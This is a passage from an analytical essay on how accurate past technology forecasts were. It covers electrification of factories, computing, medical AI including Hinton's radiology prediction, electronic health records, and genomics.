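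The last stage was unit drive, with a motor on every machine and no shafts. Factories could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, credit unit drive with making single-storey factories possible, where materials moved in a line from one machine to the next. These buildings were also cheaper, because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting.

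Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long all this took. The two productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 as 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

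Between 1909 and 1919 the electric share rose by 28 percentage points, and output per hour grew by 12%. In the next decade the share rose by 25 points, but output per hour grew by 72%. So replacing steam with electricity can't have been enough by itself to produce the larger gain. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, argued that the large gains came only when companies rebuilt their factories around unit drive. With group drive, companies often added motors but kept the old shafts and belts, so they had more equipment to pay for and not much more output. That fits the last column, where output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then recovered.

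### What the engineers predicted

Devine quoted the engineers' debates at length in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. The table applies the four questions from the start of this inquiry to four of the engineers' forecasts.

| What did they predict? | Which steps did they name? | What happened? | Which step failed or was slow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of motors, before 1901: buyers will save 20–60% of their coal | Less friction, and no power for idle machines | Group drive typically saved 20–25% | None failed, but coal was a tiny part of costs |
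| A speaker in 1895: small electric cranes will make work much faster | Without shafts the ceiling is clear, cranes can go anywhere, and workers load machines sooner | By 1912 engineers took the benefit for granted | None failed, but the speaker gave no date |
| G. S. Dunn, 1904: even very small machines will "soon" have their own motors | None in this remark | Unit drive became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War | Adoption took well over a decade |
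| F. B. Duncan, 1904: electric tools will make no permanent advance until makers redesign them around motors | Redesign first, then lasting gains | A 1928 textbook still called built-in motors a trend | The redesign, as Duncan had warned |

The forecast about coal had a sound mechanism but missed the main benefit. Fuel usually made up 0.5% to 3% of a product's cost, so even a 60% saving on fuel could cut total costs by at most 1.8%. In 1901 an engineer from the motor company Crocker-Wheeler recalled that early customers had made "other savings than those that had been promised".

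Those other savings came from higher output. In 1895 the engineer Oberlin Smith told colleagues that it hardly mattered whether motors used 5% or 20% more or less power, given their other advantages. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports from manufacturers and found that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. At the US Government Printing Office, output from the presses rose by 15%, which was worth $45,000.

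Crocker's figures described factories that had already switched, so they weren't forecasts. They probably also overstated the benefits of electric motors, because companies with good results had more reason to report them and some of the people at these meetings sold electrical equipment. The engineers were still right that higher output mattered more than fuel savings.

The engineers Devine quoted foresaw some of the gains in layout and workflow. The speaker in 1895 pointed out that loading and unloading a machine often took longer than the cutting itself, and that clear ceilings would shorten this. The Printing Office found room for forty more presses without enlarging its building. But the fuller idea of arranging every machine in the order of production comes from Devine's own account of unit drive, and none of the engineers he quoted predicted the single-storey factory.

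Sceptics named mechanisms as well. Dr C. E. Emery argued in 1895 that putting a motor on every tool was an "extreme view", because machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so one shared motor could be much smaller than the separate motors combined. He was right about this. Separate motors often needed five to seven times as much total capacity, and they usually cost more to install. Emery weighed that expense against the little power lost in short shafts. The comparison was fair if the aim was to save power, but it left out what a factory might gain by moving its machines. He also said that the best choice depended on the case, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still found it hard to choose without knowing the operating conditions.

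### Why the gains took so long

Dunn's "soon" is about as close to a date as these forecasts came. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, used early electrical engineers as his example of "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness about technology. They could see the distant future clearly, but not the obstacles just ahead of them. At least four of these obstacles delayed the gains from unit drive:

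- **Old factories still worked.** A company with a serviceable steam plant had little reason to scrap it, so unit drive spread mostly through new buildings.
- **Machines didn't fit the motors.** In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive.
- **Electricity was expensive.** Its real price fell by just 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902. It then fell by 6.8% a year over the following decade, and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920, as power companies built larger stations and longer lines. In 1909 manufacturers generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919 they were buying it for 57%.
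- **Few people knew how to design the new factories.** Architects and engineers had to learn on one site after another, so the pace of learning depended on the pace of building.

An engineer in 1904 could have estimated some of these delays. Duncan had already said that progress required redesigning tools, and a factory owner would have known roughly how long a building and its steam engine would last. These facts gave good reason to doubt that small machines would soon have their own motors. The fall in electricity prices was harder to foresee because it depended partly on the steam turbine, which power companies were only beginning to use, and partly on political changes that freed them from regulation by individual towns.

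The engineers left most of these steps out of their pathways, perhaps because the steps lay outside engineering. They described how a motor would improve a workshop. To predict when manufacturing as a whole would gain, they would also have needed to describe how thousands of owners would decide to rebuild their factories.

### Craft shops and electrical medicine

When electric drives first came on the market in the nineteenth century, they could seldom compete with steam on energy costs, so their supporters needed another argument for buying them. According to *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* (Wengenroth, 1993), the main early hope was a social one, that electric drives would overcome centralised industry and revive small businesses and craft shops.

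This forecast had the beginning of a pathway. A small steam engine burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, while a very large one could run on 1.5 pounds. Electric motors were about equally efficient at any size. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell calculated that a small business could buy five horsepower of electricity for the daily wage of the man who would otherwise tend its steam engine. Electricity therefore removed much of the large factory's advantage in the cost of power, and power companies won many small manufacturers as customers.

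Cheap power did not enable craft shops to compete with factories, so the pathway failed at its next step. Driving the machines made up less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth, so large factories kept any advantages they had in the other costs. Electricity then gave them new advantages, such as cranes and a faster flow of materials.

The evidence on jobs also suggests that electricity didn't bring a craft revival. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* used American census data from 1910 to 1940 to estimate how high-voltage power lines affected each county. The average expansion of the lines raised the share of operatives, the workers who run machines, by 3.3 percentage points and lowered the share of farmers by 2.1 points. This isn't a direct test, because operatives can work in small firms too, but a return to craft work should have raised the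 share of craftsmen rather than operatives.

Forecasts about medicine had similar gaps. In December 1900, John Elfreth Watkins predicted in the *Ladies' Home Journal* that within a hundred years people would swallow few drugs, because a painless electric current would carry medicine through the skin to the organ that needed it, such as the lungs. A century later, most people still took their medicines as pills.

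Watkins had named a real activity. An electric current can push some charged molecules through the skin, and doctors use this method in a standard test for cystic fibrosis. But once a drug is under the skin, the blood carries it around the whole body, and the current can't steer it to one organ. The amount that gets through is also too small for many drugs. In Craver's terms, Watkins had a how-possibly model that lacked the step that would have made the treatment useful, which was getting the drug from the skin to the lungs.

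### Does a correct pathway predict the right benefit?

The forecast about cranes fits well with the view that a correct mechanism let people predict the kind of benefit but not its date. The forecast about coal doesn't, because its mechanism was just as real but it directed buyers to a minor benefit.

The difference lay in how much of the process each mechanism affected. Coal was at most 3% of costs, so using it more efficiently could not transform a factory. Loading and unloading often took more time than cutting, so faster handling could make a large difference. The hope for craft shops, like the forecast about coal, relied on a change in a small part of total costs. A forecaster therefore needs to know what share of the cost or time a technology affects, as well as how the improvement works.

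The part of this interpretation about dates is harder to test, because most of the engineers gave no date that could turn out to be wrong. Giving no date is a different fault from giving the wrong one, although an investor couldn't use either kind of forecast to decide when to build a factory.

Devine's selection of quotations also limits the test. He was explaining why unit drive succeeded, so he quoted people who had understood its advantages. He had less reason to quote engineers who confidently described some other pathway and were wrong. He also noted that the advocates of unit drive were probably well ahead of common practice. The quotations show that some engineers could foresee the main benefit from its mechanism, but not what share did.

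### How much of the 1920s was electricity?

The engineers deserve less credit for their pathway if electricity caused little of the productivity growth in the 1920s. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, compared with less than 1% a year over the previous three decades or so.

David's 1990 paper compared industries and linked about half of a five-point acceleration to their growing use of electric motors on the factory floor. That half, 2.5 points a year, compounds to 28% over ten years, which is within the 20–30% range that Crocker reported from individual factories in 1901. The match may well be luck, since Crocker's range came from an informal collection of success stories.

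This account is weak on when unit drive spread, which is the stage that matters most to the argument. Devine noted that nobody ever collected full data on which factories used shafts, group drive or unit drive, so historians can't measure the spread of unit drive directly. He used debates among engineers, the design of machine tools and the growth of power companies to infer that it spread mainly after the First World War. All three kinds of evidence support that timing.

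David's later work with Gavin Wright gave electricity a smaller role. They found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups in the 1920s, which suggests a cause that affected nearly all of manufacturing. Electricity was one such cause, and the labour market was another. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The First World War and then new immigration laws reduced this flow, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50–70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers hired more carefully, workers changed jobs less often, and companies had a stronger reason to use labour efficiently.

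David and Wright think that expensive labour and electric factories reinforced each other. They showed that output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that electrified more, which is evidence that electricity contributed. But part of the benefit came from outside the pathway, because labour became expensive partly through immigration laws that Congress passed in the 1920s. An engineer in 1904 who understood unit drive perfectly would have had no reason to expect those laws.

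The same uncertainty affects comparisons with later technologies. David had written about electricity to explain why computers had so far done little to raise measured productivity. The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity had, so electricity's timetable was no guide to computers'. David replied with Daniel Sichel's estimates that the real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, against 7.0% for electric power between 1899 and 1948. Triplett thought that such estimates understated the fall for computers. David's better answer was that price had never been the only obstacle for factories, because owners also had to reorganise them.

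But David also warned against using the comparison as a forecast. He wrote that nothing about the spread of a general-purpose technology is "foreordained", and that similar statistics can come from different causes. In his 1990 paper, for example, he had noted that steam engines and factory buildings wear out, which eventually forces an owner to choose a replacement. A company's records and routines don't wear out in the same way, so it can put off reorganising them indefinitely. Anyone who predicts that a new technology will take forty years to produce benefits because electricity did is using a base rate from a single case. To make the prediction mechanism-grounded, they would have to show which of electricity's delays will happen again.

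## How accurate were forecasts about computers?

Forecasts about computers often included dates, unlike most of the engineers' arguments about electric motors, so the forecasts are easier to check.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed the list and reported that fewer than half of the predictions were good and timely.

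According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts independently rated each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant something that hadn't happened yet but still might. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, so an innovation that was late usually counted as a miss. About 45% of the predictions were accurate by this standard. The experts disagreed most about vaguely worded predictions, such as new techniques for keeping fit. The total seems fairly robust, though, because the futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, also graded the list and found that 49% had clearly come true.

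Albright sorted the predictions into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct, compared with about half or fewer in every other field. The four predictions with the best ratings were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four with the worst ratings were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap missile defence.

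Albright's explanation was that computing capabilities were already rising steadily and costs falling steadily by 1967, so a forecaster could extrapolate both trends. He also suggested that such a trend might sustain itself, because cheaper technology lets more people experiment with it, and their discoveries make it cheaper still.

Extrapolation failed in several other fields. The economist John Kay pointed out that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in new materials, transport and pharmacology would have expected far more progress than occurred. Electronics was the one large exception. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends therefore helps only if a forecaster can tell beforehand which trends will last. Nobody can learn that from a comparison made after the fact, so statistical tests of extrapolation need to include trends that did not continue.

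Kahn and Wiener were also too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. If that means they gave each prediction a 90% chance, and 45 of the 100 came true, their Brier score was

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Giving every prediction a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading, in which they meant chances of perhaps 65–90%. At 65% they would have scored 0.29, which is still worse. In their defence, they wrote that the book did not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future.

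The 80% accuracy rate in computing is harder to interpret because nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected. Lasers, communications satellites and business computers all existed by then, so some of these predictions may have looked easy.

The list gave a deadline but named hardly any steps, so a reader has to work out separately why each prediction failed. Kahn and Wiener called both nuclear excavation and human hibernation "very likely". American engineers knew that nuclear explosives could move earth, because they had blasted an enormous crater in the Nevada desert in 1962, but the fallout made the method unacceptable. Hibernation failed at a much earlier stage, since nobody knew how to put a person into that state safely.

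### Moore's trend and its partial explanation

The best-known trend in computing is the one that Gordon Moore described in 1965, when he was head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, he noted that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year, and predicted that it would go on doubling for at least ten years. Starting from about 64 components, that gives

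components in 1975 = 64 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 65,000

Moore had only a few data points, and his forecast depended heavily on the growth rate he assumed. If the number of components had doubled every two years instead of every year, chips in 1975 would have had about 2,000. The most complex chips stayed fairly close to his forecast. In 1975 he slowed it to a doubling every two years, and the industry kept near that pace for decades.

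He did more than extend a line, because he also explained why manufacturers would want more components on each chip:

cost per working component = cost of making a chip ÷ (components per chip × share of chips that work)

Adding components to a chip spreads its cost over more of them, but it also raises the risk that one fault will ruin the whole chip. At any time, therefore, the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components per chip. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965 and expected better manufacturing to raise it to about 1,000 by 1970.

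This was a real mechanism, but it explained only the direction of the trend. The formula does not determine whether the best number should double every year or every three years. Moore took the rate from his data, so his forecast combined a mechanism with an extrapolation. Chip companies later planned their investments around the trend, which helped make the forecast come true. Hospitals and regulators had no similar reason to keep pace with forecasts about medicine.

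### The computer as a diagnostician

The physician William Schwartz made a bolder claim in *Medicine and the Computer*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in December 1970 (Schwartz 1970). He expected computers to have their main effect by augmenting doctors' intellectual work and "in some cases, largely replacing" it, and he expected this to happen by 2000. He also expected the change to affect the supply of doctors and the quality of care, and warned that it would cause psychological, organisational, legal and economic problems.

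*Digital Futures Past* (2019) describes how Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted had already brought Bayesian logic into diagnosis. A program using this approach starts with the probability of each disease and adjusts it after each symptom or test result.

Schwartz returned to his forecast near the halfway point, with two computer scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, conceded that few programs, if any, were playing an active role as consultants to doctors. They explained why each design had fallen short:

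- **Mathematical methods**, such as flow charts and decision analysis, had little practical value outside very narrow problems.
- **Rule-based programs**, such as MYCIN, linked many "if this, then that" rules. New rules interfered with old ones in ways that programmers could not predict, so larger programs became unreliable.
- **Matching programs**, such as INTERNIST, compared a patient's symptoms with stored profiles of diseases. They coped badly when a disease changed over time, or when an earlier treatment had altered its signs.
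- **Causal programs** contained a model of how diseases produce their symptoms. If a patient had lost too little blood to explain their anaemia, the program looked for another cause. But these programs were impractically slow if they examined every case in detail.

Rule-based programs succeeded outside medicine, for example in finding faults on telephone lines. Schwartz and his colleagues noted that a telephone company can tolerate a missed fault more easily than a doctor can a missed diagnosis. A level of accuracy that was enough for telephone companies was therefore too low for doctors.

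They thought progress would come from causal programs, perhaps combined with some of the older methods. They wrote that, with continued research, programs that greatly assisted doctors still seemed possible by 2000, but highly unlikely much earlier.

Even this more careful forecast was too early. In 2000 few doctors consulted a computer about difficult diagnoses, and the capability itself was still missing. Programs that can discuss a wide range of cases arrived more than two decades late, in the 2020s, with large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and did not need anyone to write out the physiology by hand. Schwartz and his colleagues understood very well why the earlier programs had failed, but they could not predict from this which later design would succeed.

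### RAND's $81 billion

Other researchers hoped to save money with a simpler use of computers, keeping medical records. Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005), in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, estimated that electronic records could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. They worked at RAND, a large research organisation, and their forecast had an unusually detailed pathway:

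1. Over fifteen years, 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices adopt electronic records.
2. The different systems exchange information.
3. Doctors and nurses use the systems well and change how they work.
4. Patients leave hospital sooner, nurses do less paperwork and doctors order fewer drugs and scans.
5. Hospitals and doctors use these gains to cut spending and not to provide more care.

About $77 billion of the total came from greater efficiency, including $35 billion from shorter hospital stays and $14 billion from nurses' time. The other $4.5 billion came from preventing harmful reactions to drugs.

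The estimate depended on how Hillestad and colleagues interpreted studies in which electronic records had made no difference or made things worse. They chose to attribute such results to poor implementation, or to systems that staff had not yet learned to use effectively. In one hospital study, for example, a computer system for ordering drugs had increased medication errors, and they assumed that a carefully redesigned process would avoid this. They may have been right about some cases. But researchers will overestimate the benefits typical users can expect if they count every success and dismiss every failure as a problem with how the technology was used. Companies that sold health technology, including Cerner and General Electric, had sponsored the research.

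Hillestad and colleagues estimated what could happen if providers adopted compatible systems widely, used them effectively and made other changes to health care. They stated that these estimates were "not predictions of what will happen". Kellermann and Jones, also at RAND, wrote in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises* (2013) that the earlier paper nevertheless helped energise federal efforts to promote electronic records. They went through its conditions one at a time.

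| Condition in the 2005 forecast | What Kellermann and Jones reported in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Systems exchange information | The leading commercial systems were not designed to do so |
| Most providers adopt them | 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic system |
| Staff use them effectively | Few products were easy to use, and studies did not show the promised gains |
| Health care changes in other ways | Insurers still mostly paid a fee for each service, and many vendors designed systems mainly for documentation and billing |

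So every condition failed at least partly. Hillestad and colleagues had clearly described the most important reason in advance. A hospital pays for the system, but if patients then leave sooner, the hospital loses income and the insurer keeps the savings. Yet they did not discount the $81 billion figure for the chance that nobody would solve this problem.

Such a discount can be large. Suppose that each of the four conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, and that the savings required all four. The chance of getting the savings would be 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the expected saving would be about $19 billion. These probabilities are invented, but they show that a forecast can be unlikely to come true even when each of its steps is likely.

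RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013) mentions that annual health spending had meanwhile grown by $800 billion. This is weak evidence against the forecast. Hillestad and colleagues expected savings of about $59 billion in the tenth year, roughly 2% of the $2.8 trillion that Americans were spending by 2013. Spending could have risen by hundreds of billions even if electronic records had saved exactly as much as predicted. The studies of individual hospitals and clinics are a better test, and their results were mixed.

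Kellermann and Jones concluded that the 2005 analysis was sound and that the benefits should follow once its conditions were met. That defence is too generous, because any lack of savings can be blamed on doctors not using the systems effectively, so the forecast can never be proved wrong. To test it, researchers would have to define effective use in advance, find hospitals that met the definition and measure whether they saved money. Federal subsidies later brought electronic records to most American hospitals and doctors' offices, so low adoption can no longer be the main obstacle to the savings.

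### The productivity paradox

Kellermann and Jones called health technology the latest victim of the "productivity paradox". The phrase dates from the 1980s, when American companies were buying many computers but productivity was growing slowly. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that people could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Output per hour grew by roughly 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, about half the rate of the previous quarter-century. It then grew by nearly 3% a year for about a decade.

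In 1994, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel offered an explanation for the slow period. Computer hardware made up only about 2% of the equipment and buildings that businesses owned, so it could not have raised total output much, however good it was. The same limit had applied to the forecast that electric motors would save coal. Other economists thought that official statistics missed improvements in quality, or that companies had to reorganise first, as factories did with electricity.

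The productivity surge of the late 1990s fits the idea of reorganisation, at least in some industries. Hillestad and colleagues reported that productivity in telecommunications, securities trading and retail grew by 6–8% a year, and attributed at least a quarter to a third of that growth to information technology. Hotels had also invested but underused their systems, and saw no sizeable gains. The researchers listed features the successful industries shared, such as strong competition on price and quality and a leading firm that drove change, and found that American health care mostly lacked them. A base rate from telecommunications would therefore have been misleading for hospitals, for reasons the paper itself gave.

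### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Inside Story quotes him as saying that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The economist Joshua Gans was there. Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, separates Hinton's prediction about reading scans from his advice about training. The prediction was about a capability, within Hinton's expertise. The advice depended on an effect, that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, and at least three steps lead to it:

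1. AI reads scans better than radiologists do.
2. Hospitals let AI read scans without a radiologist.
3. The time this saves is greater than the extra time that radiologists spend on new scans and other tasks.

Hinton gave reasons only for the first step, which has partly come true. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 article by Deena Mousa, cites CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models. But most were built to detect a single condition in one type of image, and accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose scans the developers had not used. These were limits of the models then on the market, and better models may not have them.

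The second step has mostly failed so far, for reasons that accuracy alone will not fix. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes by itself, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Some hospital leaders think these rules are now the main obstacle. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, as saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but the article argues that AI isn't ready.

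For the third step, a forecaster needs to know how radiologists spend their time. Mousa cited a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went to tasks such as supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors. One reader objected that the study also counted meals and included procedures that many radiologists never perform, so a typical radiologist probably spends a larger share of their time interpreting images.

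Demand has also grown. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Taking the 36% figure at face value, suppose that AI halves the time needed to read each scan and that all other work grows in line with the number of scans:

(0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2) × 1.25 = 1.03

Hospitals would then need about 3% more radiologists' time than before. If AI did all the reading, they would need 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.80 of the original time, or 20% less. Most of the work would remain even if AI fully took over the task Hinton described, although a 20% cut would matter a great deal to people choosing a career.

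Reading scans faster may itself increase demand, because doctors order more scans when they get the results sooner. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, Vancouver General found that its radiologists became 27% more productive with X-rays and 98% more with CT scans. Nobody laid off radiologists, according to Mousa, and American use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

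The number of radiologists has grown slowly since Hinton spoke. ITN Online (2024) reported that the number enrolled to treat Medicare patients rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. An economist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez put the growth at about 10% over ten years. Hospitals would like to hire more. In May 2026 there were 7,469 job postings for radiologists, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

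Pay has risen as well, though part of the increase is inflation. Mousa gave an average of $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. American prices rose roughly 35% over the decade, so the real gain was about 10%. Quiroz-Gutierrez cited a later survey with an average of $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year.

If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, the shortage would be much worse. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives 1,090 training posts for 2010 and 1,449 for 2025, so about 1,200 a year is a fair guess for the late 2010s. Training takes at least five years, so stopping after the 2016 intake would have removed the graduates of 2022 to 2026, about 6,000 people, or a sixth of the profession.

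Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he still thinks he had the direction right, but now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate. Gans and his co-authors were more cautious soon after the 2016 talk. In their book *Prediction Machines*, they examined what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. Their forecast has held up better, but it was also easier to get right because they left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles.

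### What AI has done for breast screening

In 2016, a sceptic could have cited the history of mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer) against Hinton's forecast. American regulators approved the first computer aids for reading mammograms in 1998, after promising trials. By 2010, radiologists used them for about 74% of the country's mammograms. But in one study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Mousa described evidence that doctors relied on the software too much and took a lack of warnings to mean the image was clear.

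That precedent would have been a poor guide to newer AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer, and normally two radiologists read the high-risk mammograms and one read the rest. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

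Those percentages are the share of all cancers found by the next round that radiologists found at screening. The remainder are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, often because a woman has noticed symptoms. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

For every 100 cancers in the usual group, radiologists found about 74 at screening and 26 appeared between screenings. If these interval cancers fell by 12%, there were about 23 in an AI group of the same size. If radiologists found 80.5% of the AI group's cancers at screening, they must have found about 95. AI therefore helped them find about 21 extra cancers, while only 3 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other 18 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and earlier treatment may help those women.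 Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

The trial is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists find more cancer with less work. It did not test AI reading alone, and the time saved may be smaller in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Researchers will need to follow the women for many more years to find out whether AI-supported screening prevents deaths.

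## How accurate were forecasts about genomics?

Between 1990 and 2003, the Human Genome Project read almost all of the three billion letters of human DNA. Governments paid for it largely because they hoped it would improve medicine. Francis Collins, the geneticist who led the American effort, published forecasts with dates and a diagram of the steps he expected to lead to them. His critics responded with their own causal argument in the same years, so readers can compare the two.

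Forecasts of the Human Genome Project's duration and cost were accurate. Its planners allowed 15 years and $3 billion for the American share, and the National Human Genome Research Institute reports that the work took about 13 years and $2.7 billion.

### John in 2010

Collins (1999), in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, told doctors in Massachusetts that knowledge of the genome would "dramatically accelerate" new ways to diagnose, prevent and treat disease. "Accelerate" is a filler term, but the diagram supplied much of what it left out:

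1. Researchers trace a disease to a region of the genome and identify the gene.
2. Tests for harmful versions of the gene predict who is likely to fall ill.
3. People at high risk take preventive steps, and doctors choose drugs that suit each patient's genes.
4. Researchers work out what the faulty gene does in the body.
5. They use this knowledge to develop new drugs, or they treat the gene itself.

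Collins expected the tests first. He called new treatments "the real payoff", but thought they would generally need many more years of research.

He then described a visit to the doctor in 2010. John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol, gives a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests. A week later he learns that his lifetime risk of lung cancer is 40%, six times the average, and that his risks of colon cancer and heart disease are also high. John stops smoking and plans a colonoscopy every year from the age of 45. He also takes preventive drugs, chosen to suit his genes, that lower his risk of heart disease to normal.

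By 2010 people could post a saliva sample to a company and receive a list of their genetic risks. Collins had done so, and wrote in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010) that he found it "rather riveting", although many of the predictions had limited validity. The benefits to John did not follow. In their 2019 critical review, *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, Joyner and Paneth noted that nobody had since discovered a gene that raises the risk of lung cancer sixfold. They also cited a combined analysis of 18 studies that did not support the idea that people change their habits when they learn their genetic risks.

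In 1999, Collins had some reason to doubt that last step, because an earlier forecast had relied on it. According to *Medicine and Society*, Michael McGinnis, an American health official, had expected most people to have genetic profiles by 2000. He thought that knowing their own risks would motivate people far more than general warnings.

Collins also explained in the lecture that a positive genetic test may not predict serious illness. His example was haemochromatosis, a disorder in which iron builds up in the body. It seemed ideal for genetic screening because it affected about 1 in 300 people of northern European descent, a single mutation caused most cases, and doctors could treat it by removing blood. But many people with the mutation never became seriously ill, so doctors could not tell from a positive test what would happen to a patient. Collins did not include this difficulty in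 John's results.

The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the American public health service, replied that Collins was optimistic in expecting the necessary data by 2010, because few people were investing in the studies that could supply the data. Researchers have to follow many people with a given variant for years to learn how often they fall ill, and the diagram had no separate step for this work.

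### The dated predictions

In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) expected genetic prediction of disease and of drug response to reach mainstream medicine in "the next decade or so", and designer drugs to follow soon after. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian dated several predictions in an adapted version of the article, *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*. The table combines these with predictions from the 1999 lecture.

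| Prediction | Due | Had it happened by then? | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete human sequence | 2003 | Yes, with some gaps | Researchers closed nearly all the gaps in 2022 |
| The first genes for some of the most common illnesses | About 2007 | Yes | Thousands of variants |
| Predictive tests for many common conditions | 2010 | Companies sold them, but most predicted little | Better tests, which few doctors use |
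| Drugs to prevent heart disease, chosen by a patient's genes | 2010 | No | Not in routine care |
| Tests of drug response as standard practice for many drugs | 2020 | No | Better evidence, but still not standard |
| Genetic analysis of every tumour, with treatment to match | 2020 | For some cancers | For more cancers, but not every tumour |
| Gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness | 2020 | Mostly no | Mostly no, with more success in other diseases |

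The predictions about finding genes came true on time, but most of those about using genes in medicine came true late or not at all. This fits Wise's finding that people predicted technologies better than they predicted the effects of those technologies.

Two of the table's forecasts for 2020 can only be judged by degree. In 2021 the trade magazine GEN asked specialists to judge Collins's forecasts. The cancer doctor Jesse Salk said that oncologists routinely used genetic markers to choose drugs, but that the vision was not fully realised. Mary Relling, a pharmacist who runs such tests at a children's hospital, called testing before prescription "relatively rare". The evidence for such testing has since improved. In 2023 a European trial with nearly 7,000 patients found that testing twelve genes before prescribing reduced harmful drug reactions by about 30%. The remaining obstacles include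 doctors who don't know how to act on the results and insurers who don't always pay.

In 2010 Collins assessed six of his own predictions from an old slide and judged that all had come true, with some caveats. Some of the predictions were substantial, such as a ban on genetic discrimination, which the United States had introduced for health insurance and employment in 2008. But several were easy to satisfy, such as that tests would be "available", that many family doctors would "begin" to practise genetic medicine, and that access would remain unequal. The six did not include a prediction that fewer people would fall ill. In the same article Collins conceded that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals".

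One of his bolder forecasts, in slides in Collins (2010), *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*, was that the average life span would reach 90 by 2030. American life expectancy was about 79 in 2024, so this forecast is almost certain to fail. It also didn't explain how gene discoveries would add the extra years.

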